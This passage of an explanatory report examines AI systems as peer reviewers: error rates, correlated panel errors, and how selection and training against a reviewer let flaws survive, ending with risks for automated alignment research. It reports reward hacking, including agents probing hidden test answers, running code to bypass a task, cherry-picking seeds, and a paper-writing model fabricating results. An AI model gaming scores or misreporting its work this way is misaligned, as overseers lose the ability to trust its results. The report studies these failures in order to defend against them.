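The best AI systems found 70% to 80% of planted errors in the tests described earlier, but many of those errors were contradictions or typos, while the BMJ trials used methodological errors. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) is a closer comparison because it planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The best model found about twice the share that the BMJ's reviewers did, and the worst found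 a smaller share than the reviewers, though the papers and flaws were different.

The same four models also reviewed the articles without the planted flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews, although every article had already passed a journal's review. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them.

Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, it would have rejected three-quarters of the other's choices, so the real decisions were closer to chance than to full agreement.

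### The case that AI reviews are now better

In October 2026, King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human reviews written under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

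Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript first with the experts' guidelines and no tools, then with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI reviews with the human ones, overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and use of sources. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area. For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs in a later check, when it also had the manuscript.

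GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI reviews when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length, which suggests that it was not simply favoring AI writing. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, also chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner, 2026). Those judgments appear to cover only ten pairs of reviews, so they support GPT-5.5's preference but don't measure its size precisely.

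Incorrect claims were also about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources. This suggests good precision, but the study provides little evidence about detection because nobody had a list of the flaws in each manuscript. A review can be accurate, thorough and helpful and still miss leaked test data. Under the guidelines, reviewers were also supposed to help the author revise, not to decide whether the paper met a standard. The results therefore support using AI reviewers to advise authors much more than using them to screen papers.

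Kim and colleagues had found a smaller advantage with older models. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer.

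However, the AI reviewers in this study made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. The scientists attributed most of these errors to the models knowing too little about a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor problems. King and Worthington used a newer model, different papers and a different way of checking claims, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to progress in the models.

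### What a panel of eight models missed

Journals usually ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something different. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) tested whether panels of AI reviewers offer the same benefit. The study used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. It compared the human reviews and decisions on record with reviews by up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

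Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. Adding more models helped little. All eight together scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Even combined, the eight models' reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

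When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). In another experiment, nine models each decided whether to accept a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when working from AI reviews and on 5.8% when working from the human reviews. Some of that difference is expected because the conferences had based their decisions on the same human reviews.

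Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

### How both results can be true

King and Worthington's judges decided which of two reviews was better. Wei and colleagues measured how many of the human reviewers' points a panel of models also made. A model can write reviews that judges prefer and still miss many of the points human reviewers make.

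Suppose three people review a paper and each raises four valid weaknesses, all different. A model then raises eight valid weaknesses, four of which the people also raised. A judge who compares the model's review with any one of the human reviews could reasonably prefer the model's, even though the model missed eight of the 12 weaknesses that people raised.

Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms in a given human review, while another human reviewer raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart. Models and people can also weigh the same kinds of problem differently. The three models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) often complained about weak comparisons with existing methods, whereas human reviewers more often complained about too little detail on computing costs.

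A panel that misses 33% to 47% of human criticisms is therefore not necessarily worse than a single human reviewer, who might miss about three-quarters of them. But it is worrying that eight reviewers together still missed so many. If each had an independent 25% chance of raising any given weakness, they would together miss only about 10% (0.75^8). Eight real human reviewers would miss more than that, because some criticisms are mistaken or would occur to only one person.

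Neither study measures how many real flaws the reviewers found. The judges may have preferred the worse review, and a weakness a human reviewer raised may not be real. Wei and colleagues' main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for valid problems that only a model noticed. Human reviewers and models could even agree perfectly while all missing the same flaw, such as an author running a hundred regressions and disclosing only one.

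### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

Correlated errors limit how much each extra reviewer adds, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows by how much. Suppose *n* reviewers each score a paper, and each score has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the error in the average score has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

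σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance:

n_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Nine reviewers are worth nine independent votes if ρ, the correlation between their votes, is 0, and only one if ρ is 1. They would be worth two votes if ρ were 0.4375, because 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4375) = 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is a different task from peer review. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors on the main dataset was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. On two other datasets, the nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes. Human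 annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so their errors were also correlated, but less strongly.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9% of the time, too often for an editor to treat them as nearly certain. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

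Correlated misses reduce the combined detection rate in the same way. Suppose two reviewers each detect 60% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they detect 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both miss a flaw about 25% of the time (0.16 + 0.39 × 0.4 × 0.6), so together they detect about 75%.

### What mixing models or tools gains

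Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of models from different families should do better than a panel from one family. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 21 AI judges that checked product labels for online shops. The correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

| Number of judges | Effective votes, same family (ρ = 0.53) | Effective votes, different families (ρ = 0.34) |
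|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| No limit | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Replacing five judges from one family with five from different families adds about half an independent vote, more than adding 16 judges from the original family. But even an unlimited panel of judges from different families would be worth fewer than three independent votes. The actual panel of 21 included pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, and was worth about 2.6. It still outperformed every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel, so panels of correlated judges can still be useful. These correlations come from labelling products, and those for spotting statistical flaws could be higher or lower.

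The benefit of mixing model families may also shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match a third of the time.

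This seems to conflict with Litvak's finding that several systems together detected many more planted errors than the best one alone. The difference is that Litvak pooled the systems' findings, counting an error as detected if any one system found it. Voting will produce fewer wrong flags than pooling, but it will also reject correct flags that only one reviewer raised.

Tools can help by bringing in new evidence, whereas a second model that reads the same paper has the same information as the first. A system that retrieves the cited papers can catch a misquoted result, and a program that searches the result files can find a number that came from the wrong run. To detect undisclosed selection, an editor would do better to give one reviewer model the full logs than to ask seven more models to read the paper.

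### Whether a model gives the same verdict twice

A reviewer model can also give the same paper different scores when it reviews it more than once. In October 2026, a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang published a study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions, as Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. (Despite the article's title, 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift.) For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the share was in the low thirties.

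Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would produce ten in a row for only about 57% of papers (0.945^10). The variation was also small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. A one-point difference hardly matters to an author who wants advice, but if a filter uses a fixed threshold, a borderline paper may pass on one run and fail on the next.

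This noise also complicates research on reviewer models, since a change in score may be due to chance. *Style over Substance?* (2026) therefore measured each model's ordinary variation, by having it review ten papers ten times each, before testing how a paper's wording affects its score. Reviews also change when the model is replaced, and *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces how they drift between versions. A venue that switches versions partway through a review cycle may treat early and late submissions differently.

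An editor can reduce random variation by averaging several runs of the same model, but averaging cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. If ten runs all miss the same data leak, they are much closer to one independent review than to ten. A model that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not show that a model's reviews are accurate.

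## How selection and training against a reviewer hide flaws from it

The detection rates so far come from papers that nobody had adapted to the reviewer. In a working pipeline, an agent responds to the reviewer's verdict by dropping the draft, rewriting it or learning from its score. Flaws that the reviewer catches therefore become rarer, while those it misses remain. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can observe it and adapt.

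### Selecting, revising and training

The simplest way to optimise against a reviewer is to generate many drafts, have the reviewer read each one once, and keep only those that pass. A draft can pass because it is sound, because the reviewer is bad at spotting its flaw, or because the reviewer happened to be lenient on that reading. Nobody has to look for the reviewer's weaknesses, because drafts vary by chance and the flawed ones pass more often when their flaws are hard to spot.

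An agent can also revise one paper until the reviewer stops objecting. It then works only on the flaws the reviewer mentions and leaves the rest alone. Many revisions fix the flaw, but a revision can also just change the text so that it no longer prompts the objection. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript may be unable to tell the difference.

Reinforcement learning applies the pressure to the generator model itself. The model writes papers, a reviewer scores them, and training makes whatever scored well more likely in future. This optimises the average score over many papers. Any habit that raises the score without improving the research carries over to every later paper. (The same can happen when people supply the approval, which matters for alignment research.)

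*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge's score combines true quality, bias and random noise. The bias is whatever the judge consistently over-rewards, such as length. Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts favours all three, including noise that would not recur on a second reading. Over thousands of training examples the noise averages out, but the bias recurs, so the model can learn to produce what the judge over-rewards. In this account, reward hacking is training that raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

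*Review Arcade* (2026) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection as one cause of this effect, separate from adversarial behaviour.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flawed papers. Eighty have a flaw it catches 90% of the time, such as contradictory numbers. The other 20 have a flaw it catches only 10% of the time, such as undisclosed selection. Papers that pass go through a second round with the same reviewer.

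| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the easily caught flaw | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Papers with the rarely caught flaw | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| All remaining flawed papers | 100 | 26 | 17 |
| Share with the rarely caught flaw | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| Share the reviewer would catch next time | 74% | 35% | 14% |

The reviewer's detection rate halves in the second round because the papers have changed, not because the reviewer has become worse. An editor who measured a 74% detection rate on fresh papers would badly overestimate how many flawed papers another round could catch. The calculation assumes that each reading gives an independent chance of detection. If the reviewer missed exactly the same flaws each time, the second round would catch nothing and 26 flawed papers would remain.

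Discarding rejected papers reduces the number of flawed ones, but replacing them can increase the number with the rarely caught flaw. If agents keep writing new drafts until 100 flawed papers have passed one round, about 69 of those papers will have that flaw, compared with 20 in the first batch. In practice, some replacements would be sound, so the increase depends on how often the agents write sound drafts.

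### Systems built around a reviewer's score

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them as a conference would. The writer produced three papers from each list of references. The researchers then trained it to imitate the highest-scoring paper and avoid writing ones like the lowest-scoring, and repeated this over several rounds. A 2026 survey, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, still uses the system as its example of reviews serving as a reward.

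The writer made up its experimental results to save time. Every paper contained invented data, so the reward could not favour papers with real data.

Training raised the average score that CycleReviewer gave from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Picking the best of 100 drafts had a much larger effect, raising the score to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to accepted conference papers. Three human experts gave papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the average of about 5.5 for submissions to the ICLR conference. The experts did not score unselected drafts, so selection may still have improved the papers somewhat, but the experts' scores clearly do not support CycleReviewer's ranking of these papers above accepted ones.

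Weng and colleagues checked for reward hacking by training a second reviewer, which gave the papers an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the first. The similar scores are weaker evidence against reward hacking than they seem, because both reviewers started from the same base model and were trained on reviews for the same conference.

Newer systems run real experiments. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of which had been rejected, over five rounds. The agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then read only the latest manuscript. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in novelty or significance.

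The papers gained 1.16 points from first score to best with the guiding reviewer, and 0.65 points with a second AI reviewer whose comments the agent never saw. Vats and colleagues take the second gain as evidence of real improvement, and some of it probably is, given the new experiments. But both figures use each paper's best score across its versions, which would rise a little through luck alone. Both reviewers also saw only the manuscripts, so neither could rule out undisclosed selection.

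*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) used selection instead of training. Its system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, and for paper-writing agents, an AI reviewer's verdicts help decide which ones to develop further. One reviewer in the study accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. It accepted 64% of the papers from a writer developed with a fixed reviewer, while three other AI reviewers accepted 1%, 10% and 12% of them. No human reviewers judged the papers, so it is unclear which verdicts were most accurate.

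Training on a model's scores can also work well. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. For each research goal, the grader used a rubric, a list of requirements that was drawn from a real paper and hidden from the model being trained. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. Early training runs had produced much longer plans, so the researchers penalised plans over a fixed length. However, the experts judged plans, which have no results to report selectively.

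### Reward hacking observed during training

The clearest measurements come from models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. Researchers compared the judge used in training with stronger judges as training went on.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers, but its grades never affected the training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

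With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, but these rates were a poor guide to how often it would be wrong about the improvements that training produced.

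Training with a better judge did not solve the whole problem. On medical questions, panel models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same panel models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

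Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly responsible. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. Guidelines for reviewing papers could easily have the same imbalance. A reviewer can see whether a paper reports error bars and comparisons with other methods, but cannot easily tell whether the author ran undisclosed analyses.

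*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence on questions outside the training set. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The divergence is better evidence of reward hacking than the gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that is stricter by a constant amount could produce the gap but could not make one score fall while the other rises.

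These experiments show that models can learn to satisfy a judge without improving, and can do so within a few hundred training steps, but none of them tracked statistical flaws in papers. A generator model trained on reviewer scores might also p-hack more. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because p-hacking produces the significant results that reviewers tend to like and is rarely visible in the paper. In separate tests, AI reviewers recommended accepting many deliberately unsound papers, but those tests show what a determined author could do, not what ordinary selection or training produces.

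### A model of authors and reviewers adapting to each other

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a mathematical model of how this pressure could spread through a field. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. Each group gradually shifts towards whichever choice benefits it more. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies, and acceptance-oriented work can be sound.

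An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work, in units where an acceptance is worth 1. The main example has these values:

| | Careful assessment | Proxy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

If *y* is the share of reviews that use proxy assessment, acceptance-oriented research has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4*y*, so it is the better strategy for authors once proxy reviews exceed a quarter of the total. Acceptance-oriented research adds to the reviewing load, so reviewers' incentives depend on *x*, the share of authors who do it. Proxy assessment has an advantage of −0.2 + 0.4*x*, which makes it the better strategy for reviewers once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

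The field then settles into one of two stable outcomes, depending on where it starts. Either exploratory research and careful assessment sustain each other, or acceptance-oriented research and proxy assessment do. The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, so counting publications would not distinguish them. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.39 in the second.

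Faster production can give acceptance-oriented research a higher payoff than exploratory research even when every reviewer is careful. If an author can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, their combined payoff under careful review is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper.

Liu and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast. The loss of value depends on assuming that acceptance-oriented papers are worth less than exploratory ones. If they were worth 20% more, the second outcome would be better, at 0.78. Wang and colleagues found good evidence that AI has increased the production and reviewing of papers, but much less direct evidence of how authors adapt to new safeguards or of long-term feedback.

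### Independent reviewers and rewards from new evidence

The most direct countermeasure is to keep at least one reviewer out of training and selection. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge's score showed when the answers began to get worse, while the training judge's score gave no sign that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify flaws in any particular answer.

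An independent reviewer helps most if its weaknesses differ from the first reviewer's. In the filter example, a second round with the same reviewer cut the flawed papers from 26 to 17. A different reviewer that also caught 90% of the easy flaws but 60% of the hard ones would cut them from 26 to 8. But different models often make the same errors, as the comparison of model panels showed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, describes a case where models trained against judges that reason before scoring produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. A high score from a held-out reviewer is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. If a team repeatedly uses the held-out reviewer to choose between versions, that reviewer becomes part of the selection process.

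Yang and colleagues tried changing the target instead, randomly dropping 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score still fell, but by 16 to 18 points rather than 21.5.

Tying rewards to new evidence addresses the cause more directly, because errors in a reviewer's opinion matter less when it supplements a test of whether the work succeeds. In Iacob and colleagues' coding experiments, selection used test results as well as an AI reviewer's verdicts. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a baseline developed without the reviewer.

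For a research paper, the equivalent is to score the claimed result on data that the generator model has never used. The generator would then gain no advantage from having picked the luckiest of several variants on the original test. Rerunning the original code would not remove that advantage. Fresh data lose their value if the generator sees the score and tries again, and many questions may have no fresh data available.

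Such rewards take more time and money than a reviewer's opinion. For Vats and colleagues, each revision took about nine hours on a single graphics processor, and the full process cost about $65 per paper. Weng and colleagues used invented results to avoid running experiments during training.

### Retraining reviewers and auditing at random

Developers can also update the reviewer using papers that it wrongly approved. Iacob and colleagues did something similar by selecting new reviewers. Whenever one reviewer replaced another, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of papers from the system's own writers and 32% of human-written ones, so it no longer favoured AI papers.

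The new reviewer agreed with 80% of the human accept-or-reject decisions in the test set, fewer than the more lenient reviewer, and it accepted 32% of papers in a set where half had been accepted. The method also treated every AI paper in the pool as a reject, whether or not it had a flaw. The new reviewer may therefore have become better at recognising AI writing without getting better at finding errors.

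Retraining a reviewer on flaws it missed requires someone to find those flaws another way, such as by a rerun or by inspecting the logs. If the corrections come from another AI reviewer, the retrained one can learn to miss the same flaws. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) examines this risk by training successive reviewers on mixtures in which an earlier model had written none, 33%, 66% or all of the reviews. Even with reliable corrections, the reviewer learns only about the kinds of flaw that somebody has already found.

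Random deep audits can find the other kinds. An editor who audits only the papers that the reviewer flags will never learn what the reviewer misses, so the audits must include randomly chosen papers that passed. A fairly small number of audits can be enough. Suppose the auditors find every hidden flaw in the papers they sample. If 10% of approved papers have such a flaw, 50 audits will turn up about five. If 50 audits turn up none, the true rate is probably below 6%. An AI agent may be able to do some of this work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six training runs in which reward hacking had occurred. Six runs is a small sample, and the result doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

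Changing authors' behaviour takes many more audits than measuring a flaw rate does. In Liu and colleagues' example, acceptance-oriented research benefits authors unless proxy assessment decides less than a quarter of submissions. If every ordinary reviewer uses proxy assessment, outside auditors would have to assess more than 75% of all papers. The threshold is high partly because audited authors in the model receive a careful decision but no further penalty for a flaw.

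Another option is to pay reviewers for careful work. In the model, a temporary payment can be enough if it lasts until careful review continues without it. Liu and colleagues did not subtract the cost of either policy from its benefits, and these thresholds come from the model's illustrative numbers, not from a trial.

Under either policy, anyone looking for undisclosed selection needs the complete logs and enough time to read them.

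## What this means for automated alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI agents to take on more of this work. Flaws that reviewer models miss could then end up in the evidence used to argue that a new AI system is safe.

### The plan under test

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. An existing agent, Agent N, works with people on alignment research for its successor, Agent N+1. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. "Safe" here means not scheming, where scheming is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to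 assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research with each new agent.

This outline draws on proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. It requires that the first agent in the chain is not scheming. The hope is that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor if the successor is only a little more capable.

Companies already write assessments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

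Outside reviewers have had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section* from the report alone. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

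### How much research agents already do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

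In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. No type of task was fully autonomous. Claude itself rated the tasks, so the 26% figure depends on a model's judgment.

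These figures cover all AI research, and safety is a small part of it. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, although safety work usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

Faster research leaves less time for checking. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers are in much the same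 position as a reviewer who sees a paper without its code and logs.

### An alignment problem with a clear score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a real alignment problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are.

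The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model),

where each term is a test score. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers. If it scores 65% after training on the weak model's answers, the PGR is 5/20 = 0.25.

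Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on two other datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gave no improvement beyond noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore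 still be untested at that scale.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. On coding, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Others worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

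The agents could also submit results as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent engaged in post-hoc selection by trying many random seeds, keeping the model with the best test score and using it to train the next one.

The researchers found and disqualified the entries that gamed the task, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only with a very strict limit of about ten over hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts passed tests on data of a different kind from the training data. The results on entirely new datasets are therefore better evidence of progress than the 0.97 result, which the agents reached while repeatedly seeing their test scores.

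### Why errors could survive review

Weak-to-strong supervision suits automation because it has a single, objective score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important parts of a safety assessment have no comparable score.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no such test and on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper is concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is systematically flawed.

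Measuring alignment is hard to supervise. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, or signals from inside the model. Someone must then judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts behaviour in real use. Combining many results that may share a weakness is also hard to supervise.

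If people judge such work badly, agents trained on their judgements will learn the same errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why these errors may be harder to spot than those in human research:

- Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, which is the same filter effect that arises when agents write for a reviewer model.
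- Agents can make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model being tested what the test is for.
- Agents that share training data and internal weights may make the same mistakes as one another.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to check carefully.
- Future alignment methods may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

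In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

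Some of these steps have measurements behind them, but others are only arguments.

| Step | Closest measurement | What is still argument |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make serious errors in research | 114 of 135 submissions failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* | How many such errors would survive review in alignment research |
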